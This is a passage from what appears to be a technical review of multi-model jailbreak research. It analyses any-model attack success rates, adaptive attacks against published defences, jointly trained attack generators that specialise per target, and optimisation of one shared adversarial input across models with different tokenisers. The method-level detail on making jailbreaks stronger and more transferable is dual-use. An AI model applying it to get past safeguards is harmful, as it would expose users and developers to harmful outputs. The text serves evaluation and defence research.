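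An attacker who needs only one answer already has it once an input works on model A, so that input comes too late to help. Until then, the attacker can learn only from failed attempts at the same request, such as those that produce a partial answer, or from successes on other requests. An attacker who wants every model to fail can use A's successes directly against the other models. Measured transfer between models is therefore weaker evidence for the wide-net-casting scenario than it seems, unless what transfers is a strategy that also works on new requests.

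An attacker who must send the same input to every model can miss the best input by searching against each model separately, even with unlimited time. Suppose there are three possible inputs. The first breaks model A 60% of the time and never breaks model B, the second does the reverse, and the third breaks each model 50% of the time. A search against either model alone would pick one of the first two, which gives a 60% chance of breaking at least one model. The third input gives a 75% chance if the models fail independently, but the attacker would only discover this by evaluating the models together.

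### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

Separate attacks can also understate the danger for a reason that has nothing to do with coordination. When an attack succeeds, it proves that a harmful input exists. When it fails, the attacker may simply not have found one. Write $s_m^n(x)$ for the result of sending input $x$ to model $m$ for request $n$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the judge makes no mistakes and each model always gives the same answer to the same input, then

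$$\mathrm{WASR} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigvee_{m=1}^{M}\max_{x}\, s_m^n(x).$$

The right-hand side is the group's true vulnerability, the share of requests for which some input would break at least one model. Nobody can calculate it by trying every input, because there are far too many.

There is no general shortcut either. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that for a single model, an efficient attack with any guaranteed level of performance would have to find a harmful input whenever one exists. Such an attack would solve neural network verification, which is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Researchers can prove upper limits on vulnerability in narrower settings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives one for attacks that make only small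 changes to an input, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks, which can rewrite the input completely.

If the judge makes mistakes, the measured rate can be higher than the true one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scores the same attacks in several ways and shows how far judges can disagree. A fine-tuned classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, an attack based on nested fiction, while a language-model judge counted 56 out of 150. But for requests translated into less common languages, the classifier reported success rates of 50% to 80%, while the language model reported 6% or less. Without human labels, there is no way to know which judge was right.

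Franco checked this more carefully than most, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. For one attack on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the apparent successes met this standard. The judges never saw answers that the first automatic scorer had rated harmless, so Franco describes his rates as lower bounds. These bounds apply to the models on their own, since a company's filters and monitoring would stop some of these attacks in practice.

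None of this favours coordination in particular. If a search misses harmful inputs, a better separate search might find them just as well as a coordinated one. A small search can also make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank or grade text. In its experiments, extra training seemed to reduce attack success much more with a small search than with a larger one.

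### Attacks that adapt to their target

A coordinated attack adapts to a group of models. Researchers have done far more work on attacks that adapt to one target, and most of it finds that testing with fixed attacks understates the danger, often badly.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For each, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it a lot of computing power. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for another user, but the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers,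 which retrains the model.

These comparisons mix two changes, because the new attacks were better suited to the defence and also used far more resources. A test of MELON comes closer to separating them. MELON defends against prompt injection by running the model twice and comparing the actions it tries to take. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time through repeated attempts alone, and the rate rose to 95% when the attackers gave it full details of the design.

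Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans together succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it doesn't measure how well a typical participant did.

Other researchers agree that defences need adaptive testing. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a prerequisite for credible safety claims. The paper describes how Schwinn and Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models on every request after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Later measurements, mostly of prompt injection, suggest that the increase in success from adaptive attacks varies a great deal. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average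 success rate across defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attack to 41.8% with the best adaptive one. On a second model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found that most defences that stopped a fixed attack did much worse against an adaptive one. But the fixed attack did better in a few cases, mainly against defences that were already weak. Evaluators who want the tightest lower bound on the threat should therefore run both attacks and count a success by either.

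Adaptive tests can also change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed attacks, but ACT did better against an attacker trained specifically on each protected model. That attacker succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% of the time against BCT, both well below the near-100% rate on unprotected models.

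In Franco's tests of three current commercial models, the tree search succeeded far more often than fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, on two of them. The disguises worked on 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, compared with 8.5% and 5.0% for the tree search. The comparison is a little unfair to the disguises, because he tried six on each request and counted every attempt. But even if every success had been on a different request, the disguises would have broken Opus 4.8 on only 1.0% of requests and Fable 5 on 0.2%. On the third model, Fable 5.1, however, rewriting the request once in a persuasive style, with no feedback from the model, worked 7.6% of the time, almost as often as the tree search.

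At least one defence has held up against adaptive attackers. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), no attacker got the system to authorise a forbidden action, even with full knowledge of the defence. The test had only 30 scenarios, but the design also comes with a proof that inputs can't authorise such actions. That proof covers what the system is allowed to do, whereas the harm from a jailbreak is usually in the text of the answer, for which there is no comparable proof.

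## How can attacks be trained together so that each specialises in one model?

Xiang and colleagues train several attack generators jointly against a group of models, whereas an adaptive attacker tailors an attack to one defence. Their method controls how much each generator learns from each harmful request. With it, they broke at least one of four small language models on every test request, compared with 92.3% of requests when they trained the generators separately.

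Each target model has its own generator, with the same loss function as in separate training. The generators share one update per request, rather than each learning fully from it, and those with the lowest losses on that request get most of the update. These shares, or weights, are the only link between the generators.

The aim is for each generator to cover different requests, as in the fraud and malware example, because the attacker needs only one answer to each request.

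### Multiple choice learning

Machine-learning researchers worked on a similar problem long before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012), in *Multiple Choice Learning*, wanted software that could cut an object out of a photograph in several ways and let the user pick the best version. The usual approach was to train one model and take its highest-scoring outputs, but in their tests these were nearly identical. So they trained several predictors together and penalised the set only for its best member:

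$$L(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_M) = \min_m \ell(y, \hat y_m)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y_m$ is the output of predictor $m$, and $\ell$ measures the error. For one photograph, six predictors produced cut-outs that got between 3.4% and 53.8% of the pixels wrong, and the set's loss counted only the 3.4%. One of the six had learned to pick out foliage, which was useless for most photographs but did not increase the set's loss when another predictor did well.

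The any-model rate has the same structure. If a failed attack costs 1 and a successful one costs 0, then the cost of attacking model $m$ with request $n$ is $1 - s_m^n$, and

$$\mathrm{WASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_m \,(1 - s_m^n).$$

Maximising the any-model rate therefore means minimising a best-of-the-set loss, with jailbreak attempts in place of cut-outs.

Guzman-Rivera and colleagues trained their predictors by alternately assigning each example to the predictor with the lowest loss on it and retraining each predictor on the examples assigned to it. Neither step can raise the total loss, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution if the first assignment was bad.

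Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016) adapted the idea to deep neural networks in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) describes the resulting rule, called winner-takes-all, which computes every predictor's loss on an example and then updates only the predictor with the smallest loss. *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling* later used the idea to train a language model to offer several plausible continuations of a text.

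Xiang and colleagues first tried two simple versions on jailbreaks. In the first, they ranked the separately trained generators once, assigned each request to the generator with the lowest loss, and trained each generator further on its own requests. In the second, they applied winner-takes-all at every training step. On the four language models, the first version raised the any-model rate from 92.3% to 95.1%, and the second raised it to 95.8%. With SmoothLLM protecting every model, the rate rose from 61.5% to 64.1% with the first version and 64.9% with the second.

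### Why the early leader may be the wrong choice

Winner-takes-all training can make the wrong generator specialise in a request. In an invented example, generator A has a loss of 1.2 on a request early in training, and generator B has a loss of 1.3. With enough training A could reach 0.8 and B could reach 0.2, so B should specialise in this request. But winner-takes-all updates A, whose loss falls to 1.1, and then updates A again because its lead has grown. B stays near 1.3 unless training on other requests happens to help it.

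Ranking the generators only once has a similar flaw, because their losses are measured before they specialise and so only roughly indicate how well each would perform afterwards.

Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*, had studied this weakness in general. A predictor that starts far from the data may never have the lowest loss on any example, so it never gets updated and stays useless, a problem researchers call collapse. In one test with 49 predictors and three clusters of points, winner-takes-all training left some predictors unused. An earlier remedy gave the losing predictors a small constant share of each update, but this pulled them all towards the average of the data.

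Perera and colleagues' solution imitates annealing, the slow cooling of a metal. Training starts at a high "temperature", so every predictor gets nearly the same share of each update. In their setting, this makes all the predictors converge on the average answer. As the temperature falls, the predictors split into groups, then smaller groups. By the end, each example updates only its best predictor. *Compote* (2026) applies the same approach to recommender systems, also to prevent collapse.

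Perera and colleagues' predictors all aim at the same answers and are interchangeable, whereas each jailbreak generator targets a different model. The generators would therefore learn different things even if each received an equal share of every update. Annealing is still useful because it delays the choice of specialist until each generator has had some training.

### Choosing the weights

At training step $t$, write $\ell^m$ for the loss of generator $m$ on the current request and $\eta^m$ for its weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. To favour the generators with low losses, Xiang and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

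$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \eta^m \ell^m .$$

On its own, this puts all the weight on the lowest loss, which is winner-takes-all again. They therefore require the weights to stay somewhat spread out, as measured by their entropy:

$$H(\eta) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \eta^m \log \eta^m \;\ge\; \log M \cdot \frac{T-t}{T}$$

The entropy $H$ of the weights is 0 when one generator has all the weight and $\log M$ when all $M$ generators have equal weight. The minimum allowed entropy, or floor, starts at $\log M$ and falls linearly almost to 0 over the $T$ training steps. $e^{H}$ is the effective number of generators sharing the update. With four models, this number at the floor is 4 at the start, 2 halfway through and close to 1 at the end.

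The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this constrained problem into an equation for each weight. With a multiplier $\beta$ for the entropy floor and $\nu$ for the requirement that the weights add up to 1, the condition for generator $i$ is

$$\ell^i + \nu + \beta\,(1 + \log \eta^i) = 0 .$$

Solving for $\log \eta^i$ gives $-\ell^i/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every generator. Exponentiating and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives

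$$\eta^i = \frac{e^{-\ell^i/\beta}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\ell^m/\beta}} .$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with $\beta$ as the temperature. Perera and colleagues had derived the same weights from an entropy constraint.

The derivation leaves out the rule against negative weights. The result still holds because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a weight leaves zero, so a small enough weight on an unused generator always adds more entropy than loss. Xiang and colleagues instead argue that an entropy floor above zero keeps every weight positive, which isn't quite right, since weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 also have positive entropy.

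Nobody has to choose $\beta$ by hand, because the floor determines it. Writing $\tau = 1/\beta$ and $\bar\ell$ for the weighted average loss, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\tau \sum_{m=1}^{M} \eta^m (\ell^m - \bar\ell)^2 .$$

The sum is a variance, so it is positive whenever the losses differ. Entropy therefore rises with $\beta$, and if a single generator has the lowest loss, exactly one value of $\beta$ matches each entropy floor between 0 and $\log M$. Finding that value took 0.14 milliseconds on average, so the weighting adds almost nothing to training time.

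Suppose four generators have losses of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on a request, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.571, gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The entropy of these weights is 0.95, about 68% of $\log 4$, and the floor falls to that level about 32% of the way through training. The next table shows the weights for the same four losses at other points.

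| Share of training completed | Entropy floor | $\beta$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | infinite | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.45, 0.28, 0.17, 0.10 |
| 32% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.77, 0.18, 0.04, 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00, 0.00 |

Another reason to favour the leading generator is that improving it most increases the chance of breaking at least one model. If each loss were exactly $-\log p_m$, where $p_m$ is the chance that generator $m$ succeeds, a small reduction in that loss would raise the chance of breaking at least one model in proportion to the odds, $p_m/(1-p_m)$. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann weights would be proportional to $p_m$, which ranks the generators in the same order. The weights therefore roughly match the benefit of improving each generator, at least when the losses track the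 chances of success.

In practice, an image generator's loss may not be a good guide to how likely its images are to jailbreak a model. The generators learned to imitate images that an earlier attack had produced, and they appear to have kept their ordinary image-making loss throughout, so a low loss means close imitation.

The losses also come from attacks on different models. If attacks on one model generally produce lower losses, the generator for that model will get the largest weight on nearly every request, whether or not it is the best specialist. The formula doesn't correct for this, and Xiang and colleagues don't report how many requests each generator had the largest weight on.

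Another side effect of fixing the entropy is that losses of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give exactly the same weights at each point in training as the losses in the table, because $\beta$ shrinks to match the smaller gaps. Perera and colleagues fix the temperature instead, and at a temperature of 0.5 their method would give these losses weights of about 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Xiang and colleagues' version follows its schedule in concentrating weight on the leading generator, even when the losses are nearly equal. This does no harm if all the generators would do equally well, but it could pick the wrong specialist if the small differences are noise.

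### Results on open models

Joint training beat separate training in every comparison Xiang and colleagues report. The table shows any-model rates on AdvBench. The two middle columns are calculated from the separately trained generators' single-model rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Models | Safeguard | Separate training (%) | Separate, if independent (%) | Highest possible with the same single-model rates (%) | Joint training (%) |
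|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model families | None added | 92.3 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| | SmoothLLM | 61.5 | 71.5 | 100 | 76.7 |
| | RobustKV | 56.1 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama family | None added | 50.2 | 73.6 | 100 | 73.3 |
| Four multimodal families | None added | 93.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | VLGuard | 37.5 | 52.0 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| | IMMUNE | 36.9 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 47.8 |
| | ASTRA | 30.7 | 36.4 | 42.5 | 42.0 |

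The two 100% results are among the weaker evidence for joint training, because separate training had already come close. The AdvBench test probably used 104 requests. If so, successes rose from 96 with separate training to 104 with joint training for language models, and from 97 to 104 for multimodal models. The number of requests isn't certain, because a few rates, such as the 42.0% for ASTRA, don't fit a test of 104 requests, even as averages over five runs.

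A perfect score on such a small test also doesn't mean that an attack always works. An attack that fails on 2% of harmful requests in general would still succeed on all 104 requests in a random sample about one time in eight.

Joint training helps more where separately trained attacks succeed less often. With SmoothLLM, it broke at least one model on about 16 more requests out of 104 than separate training did. With RobustKV, the difference was about 17. Within the Llama family, it was 24, and most of that gain remained when Xiang and colleagues added safeguards. Joint training raised the success rate from 33.1% to 51.9% under SmoothLLM and from 28.5% to 40.6% under RobustKV.

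Results were similar on MM-SafetyBench, the larger multimodal test set. Joint training raised the any-model rate from 93.7% to 100% without added safeguards, from 40.2% to 53.5% with VLGuard, from 37.2% to 50.1% with IMMUNE and from 32.9% to 43.6% with ASTRA. Among the LLaVA models, whose weaknesses might overlap more, the rate on AdvBench rose from 89.4% to 99.6%.

All these figures depend on the same judge, Beaver-Dam-7B, which also picked the best of the group's answers to each request. Xiang and colleagues compared its picks with human choices for 100 requests and found that they matched 99% of the time. This supports the judge's choice of the best answer, but it doesn't test whether the judge correctly classifies that answer as a jailbreak.

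### How much of the gain is specialisation?

If joint training only spread the generators' successes over different requests, each model's own success rate would stay the same or fall. The any-model rate could then not exceed the sum of the separate rates. All the joint results fall within this limit, so specialisation alone could in principle explain them.

With ASTRA, the separately trained generators had single-model rates of 10.6%, 12.4%, 14.3% and 5.2%, which add up to 42.5%. Joint training reached an any-model rate of 42.0%. If the single-model rates didn't rise, specialisation must have been almost perfect, with hardly any request breaking more than one model. It seems more likely that some of the rates rose, but Xiang and colleagues don't report the single-model rates after joint training.

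The Llama results fit the specialisation account better. The Llama models' failures had overlapped heavily under separate attacks, and joint training raised the any-model rate to 73.3%, almost exactly what the old single-model rates would give if the models failed independently. This could happen if separate training had taught all four generators to handle the same easy requests and joint training reduced that overlap. But higher single-model rates could also produce the same any-model rate.

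Xiang and colleagues also looked for specialisation directly. They ran all the AdvBench requests through the trained generators and made word clouds from the requests that each handled best. The keywords differed between generators. When they plotted the requests by meaning, each generator's requests fell in fairly separate regions. These results suggest that the generators specialised by topic.

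But the word clouds include requests from training, and there are none for the separately trained generators. Those generators might also have done best on different topics, because each faced a different model. Counting how often the generators' successes overlapped before and after joint training would be more informative.

Joint training might also strengthen a generator for reasons unrelated to the other models. It gives little weight to requests on which a generator does badly, so the generator is trained less on something it may never learn. An attacker with a single target could do much the same by dropping that generator's hardest requests, so part of the gain may come from better training rather than coordination. Xiang and colleagues don't report a test of this, which would involve training each generator separately on a subset of requests chosen only by its own losses.

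### Which parts of the method matter?

Xiang and colleagues compared twelve ways of training the generators, all on the four multimodal models and AdvBench. The first controls for training time.

| How the generators share each update | Any-model rate, no safeguard (%) | Any-model rate, VLGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, with extra training time | 93.4 | 37.5 |
| Assign each request once, to the lowest loss | 95.5 | 40.6 |
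| Assign each request once, to every generator that succeeded | 95.6 | 40.9 |
| Winner-takes-all at every step | 95.8 | 41.1 |
| Give the lowest loss a fixed large share | 96.1 | 41.7 |
| Weight by the inverse of the loss | 96.2 | 41.9 |
| Raise the lowest loss's share gradually to 1 | 96.7 | 42.4 |
| Entropy floor set at random | 97.2 | 44.5 |
| Entropy floor fixed at half of $\log M$ | 98.0 | 45.2 |
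| Entropy floor falling along a cosine curve | 100 | 50.6 |
| Entropy floor falling exponentially | 100 | 50.7 |
| Entropy floor falling in a straight line | 100 | 50.8 |

The VLGuard column is more useful, because the best and worst results in the other column differ by only about seven requests. On VLGuard, every scheme that favoured the leading generator did a little better than extra training time alone. Schemes with an entropy floor did better still, and those with a falling floor did best.

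Xiang and colleagues take this as support for their derived weights over simple rules. The simple rule closest to their main method also starts with equal weights and gradually raises the leader's share to 1. It scored 42.4% with VLGuard, compared with 50.8% for the main method. But the two differ in speed as well as form. If the leader's share under the simple rule rises at a steady rate, it reaches about 0.63 halfway through training, and the other three generators get 0.125 each. For the losses in the worked example, the main method gives the leader 0.77 at that point and the last generator 0.01. A faster version of the simple rule might have closed some of the gap.

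The derivation proves only that the weights are the best choice at a single step, for the current losses and a given entropy floor. It also leaves open whether following them leads to the highest any-model rate at the end of training. Minimising the original best-of-the-set loss is NP-hard even in Perera and colleagues' simpler setting, and they only conjecture that slow cooling would keep the solution optimal.

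The exponentially falling floor scored 100%, which is hard to explain from its formula as printed in the paper. That formula, $\log M \times 0.99^{t/T}$, falls by only 1% over the whole of training, so for the losses in the worked example, even the final weights would be about 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. Training with nearly equal weights is almost the same as training the generators separately for longer, which reached only 93.4%.

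The formula is probably a misprint. Exponential decay would more usually multiply the floor by 0.99 at every step, taking it below 1% of its starting value within the first sixth of training. The generators would then have trained mostly under conditions close to winner-takes-all, which scored 95.8% on its own. In that case, a short period of shared training at the start may be enough. If the formula is correct as printed, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unequal weights produce the gain. The code would show which version Xiang and colleagues ran.

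They also tried training the generators jointly from scratch, without first training them separately. This reached 100% without added safeguards and 50.7% with VLGuard, almost the same as the main method, so an attacker wouldn't need to start with finished generators. Multiple choice learning is often sensitive to its starting point, so the result fits Perera and colleagues' argument that annealing makes training more robust.

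### Transfer to closed models

Xiang and colleagues tested joint training on closed models as they had tested separate training, by developing the images on four open surrogates. Qwen2-VL stood in for Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-9B for GLM-4V-Plus, each from the same developer as its target. Gemma 3 stood in for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google built the two families from the same research and technology. MiniGPT-4 stood in for GPT-4o, largely because earlier papers had used it that way.

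| | Separate training (%) | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 43.6 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| Any model, observed | 69.5 | 86.8 |
| Any model, if independent | 91.4 | 95.4 |

Attacks don't obviously transfer better when the surrogate and target share a developer. Under both kinds of training, the images succeeded more often against GPT-4o, whose surrogate came from a different developer, than against Gemini or Qwen-VL-Max. This may be because the closed models differ in how well they resist attacks. Xiang and colleagues say their pairings of surrogate and target work better than random ones, but give no figures.

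The rate rose against every closed model, so specialisation can't fully explain the higher any-model rate. But overlap also seems to have fallen, since the gap between the observed rate and the rate expected under independence shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 9.

How much the lower overlap contributed depends on how it is measured. With separate training, the any-model rate was 76% of its independence figure. If joint training had also reached 76%, its any-model rate would have been 72.5%, so by this measure lower overlap accounts for about 14 of the 17 points gained.

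If we instead count the requests on which all four models resisted, most of the gain appears to come from stronger attacks on each model. All four resisted on 30.5% of requests under separate training, about 3.5 times the rate expected under independence, and on 13.2% under joint training, about 2.9 times the expected rate. If the ratio had stayed at 3.5, the attacks would still have broken at least one model on about 84% of requests, compared with the actual 86.8%, so lower overlap would account for only about 3 points of the gain.

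The reason for the stronger attacks is unclear. A generator that concentrates on requests it handles well might produce images that transfer better, even to a model it never trained on. Longer training could also have helped. It made little difference against the open models, but Xiang and colleagues don't report the same control for the closed ones.

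## Can a single input be optimised to break many models?

Xiang and colleagues' generators make a different input for each model, but someone who wants to publish one jailbreak that works everywhere needs the same text to break every model. Researchers have found inputs that break several open models at once, but using the same input for several models tends to lower the success rate, mostly against the most resistant model. In one experiment, the success rate against Llama 3 was 80.7% for an attack aimed at it alone and 62.9% for an attack that also had to break two other models.

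### How to score a shared input

An automated search tries many inputs and keeps the best, so the attacker has to turn several models' results into a single score. Write $\ell_m(x)$ for the loss of input $x$ on model $m$. The simplest choice is to minimise the average loss:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m(x)$$

An attacker who is mainly worried about the most resistant model can minimise the highest loss instead:

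$$\min_x \; \max_m \; \ell_m(x)$$

Or the attacker can ignore the losses and count the models that give way, with $s_m(x) = 1$ for each success:

$$\max_x \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m(x)$$

These objectives can disagree. In the invented example below, a model gives way whenever its loss is below 1.

| | Loss on model A | Loss on model B | Loss on model C | Average loss | Highest loss | Models broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
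| Input 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |

If the search has found only inputs 1 and 2, input 1 is better by average loss and by the number of models broken, since it breaks two models easily. Input 2 is better when judged by its highest loss on any model, since it breaks none yet but comes close on all three. For an attacker who needs every model to fail, input 2 may well be the better one to continue from. Once the search finds input 3, which breaks every model, that input is best by highest loss and by number of models broken, but input 1 is still best by average loss.

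There is a case for the average all the same. If each loss is $-\log p_m(x)$, where $p_m(x)$ is the probability that model $m$ begins with the agreeable opening, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\log \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x).$$

Minimising the average loss therefore maximises the product of the probabilities, which is the chance that all the models open agreeably when each samples its words at random. That chance is about 9% for input 1 and 7% for input 3, so choosing by average loss correctly favours input 1. This method goes wrong when models always choose the most likely next token, as they do in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments. For a given input, each model then either always gives the agreeable opening or never does, so lowering its loss from 0.9 to 0.1 may not help the attacker.

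The objectives also steer the search differently. The average gives every model's gradient equal weight, including models that have already given way. The highest loss follows only the gradient of the most resistant model, so a change that helps there can undo progress on the others, and the search may swing back and forth. A compromise is to minimise

$$\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\ell_m(x)/\beta}\Big),$$

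which approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the highest loss when $\beta$ is small. Its gradient weights each model in proportion to $e^{\ell_m/\beta}$. For input 1, with $\beta = 1$, model C gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each. These weights are the reverse of the ones Xiang and colleagues use, which favour the lowest loss because their attacker needs only one model to answer.

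Using either the compromise or the highest loss assumes that losses are comparable across models. If one model's losses are generally high, the search will keep optimising against that model even after the input has broken it.

Counting the models an input breaks avoids this problem but gives the search little guidance, because most small changes to the input leave the count the same. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues address this in a joint version of AutoDAN, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. They rank prompts by the number of models broken, then by the judge's average confidence that the answers are harmful, and then by its confidence for the models that score near the bottom of the group. The last step is meant to favour prompts that make progress on the most resistant models, but it applies only when two prompts have exactly the same average confidence.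 That will rarely happen, so in practice the attack ranks by count and then by average.

Minimising the average loss across several models is the oldest approach. In 2017, Liu and colleagues optimised images against several image classifiers at once, hoping to fool another that they couldn't inspect. In 2023, Zou and colleagues did much the same with language models, combining the losses of several open models to find GCG suffixes that also worked on closed ones. In a 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues disputed how general such suffixes were.

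### Models that divide text differently

Language models read text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Each model family tends to have its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. This makes it harder to optimise one input against several models at once. GCG uses a model's gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a different token replaced the one at a given position. An attacker can add these estimates together across models only if the models share a tokeniser, because otherwise the positions don't line up and the lists of possible replacements differ.

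Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues get round this by passing suffixes between models as text. In their joint version of GCG, the models take turns providing the gradient, which is used to pick replacements from that model's own tokens. The program converts the resulting suffixes back into text, and every model scores them. The other models' scores can rule out a bad change, but their gradients don't help find a good one until their turn. The team's joint version of BEAST needs no gradients. It builds a suffix one token at a time from words to which the models assign a high probability, with each model supplying roughly the same number of candidates.

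They also divide each model's loss by the number of tokens in the text it scores. Otherwise, a model would count for more in the average just because its tokeniser splits the text into more tokens.

*CCJA* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a readable passage and adjusts its internal representation in BERT, a small language model that is good at filling in missing words, instead of searching over tokens directly. BERT turns the adjusted representation back into text, and a table matches BERT's tokens to those of the model under attack. Every target's loss depends on the same representation, so the attack can add the gradients there even if the targets' tokenisers differ. A separate loss term keeps the passage close to the original so that it stays readable.

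### What it costs to share

Zhou and colleagues tested shared inputs on AdvBench requests, starting with one target model and then adding a second and a third. They weighted the targets equally in the loss. The table shows the success rates, with models that the attack did not target in italics. The top row gives the results of separate attacks on each model.

| Models attacked together | Mistral v0.3 (%) | Vicuna 7B (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Mistral v0.2 (%) | Llama 2 (%) |
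|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each attacked alone) | 95.6 | 98.3 | 80.7 | 91.4 | 67.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 only | 95.6 | *90.6* | *47.3* | *84.8* | *38.9* |
| Mistral v0.3 and Vicuna | 94.1 | 95.1 | *51.7* | *85.2* | *39.8* |
| Mistral v0.3, Vicuna and Llama 3 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 62.9 | *88.5* | *40.8* |

Using one shared input lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 percentage points on Mistral v0.3 and 6 on Vicuna, but by almost 18 on Llama 3. This is to be expected when the attack optimises an average loss, because good results on two easy models can make up for a poor result on a hard one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the models being vulnerable to different inputs, which makes it hard to find one that works well on all of them. But the starting text also differed. In the separate attacks, each model wrote its own starting passage. In the joint attack, each model wrote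 a passage, and the models then scored the passages to choose one for all of them. Some of the decline on Llama 3 may come from starting with a passage that suited it less well.

The single-model rates limit how often an attacker could have broken all three models with the same request. The shared input broke all three on at most 62.9% of requests, the rate for Llama 3, and on at least 48.5%, the share if no request failed on more than one model. The same calculation for separate inputs gives a range of 74.5% to 80.7%. So if the tests used the same requests, an attacker who could send each model its own input would certainly have broken all three more often.

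A less obvious alternative to joint optimisation is to attack only the most resistant model and send the resulting input to all of them. Zhou and colleagues report that inputs developed on Llama 2 or Llama 3 lost no more than 5% of their success when transferred to Mistral or Vicuna. If so, inputs made for Llama 3 alone would break all three models on at least 64% of requests, which is above the joint attack's maximum of 62.9%. The comparison is rough because it draws on two separate experiments, but in this group of one resistant model and two weak ones, the attacker seems to have gained nothing from optimising against all three together. A group of models that resist different things would be a fairer test of joint optimisation.

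All these rates come from a lenient test that counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals such as "I'm sorry". When Zhou and colleagues rescored the separate attacks with Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, the rate fell from 95.6% to 84.4% for Mistral v0.3 and from 80.7% to 73.7% for Llama 3. They report only the lenient scores for the shared inputs.

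Adding targets helped a little against models outside the group. Going from one target to three raised success by 3.7 points against Mistral v0.2 and by 2.0 points against Llama 2. Much of the success against Mistral v0.2 may have little to do with the search, because a passage the model wrote itself worked against it on 78.0% of requests before any optimisation. The Llama 2 result is better evidence that something in the optimised text carries over, because the shared input worked on 40.8% of requests, compared with only 15.6% for Llama 2's own starting passage.

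The same trade-off appeared when Zhou and colleagues optimised one passage for many requests instead of many models. As they added requests, the passage's success rate against Llama 3 fell from 80.5% to 62.9% on the requests it was optimised for, but rose from 55.3% to 59.7% on new ones.

They then used passages optimised on three open models as starting points for existing black-box attacks on closed models. With PAIR, one of these attacks, the success rate on the stricter judge rose from 35.4% to 49.3% against GPT-4o and from 5.1% to 15.4% against Claude 3.5. It is unclear whether the joint optimisation caused these gains, because the results don't include a comparison with passages optimised on just one open model, which might have helped as much.

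### Why does a jailbreak carry over?

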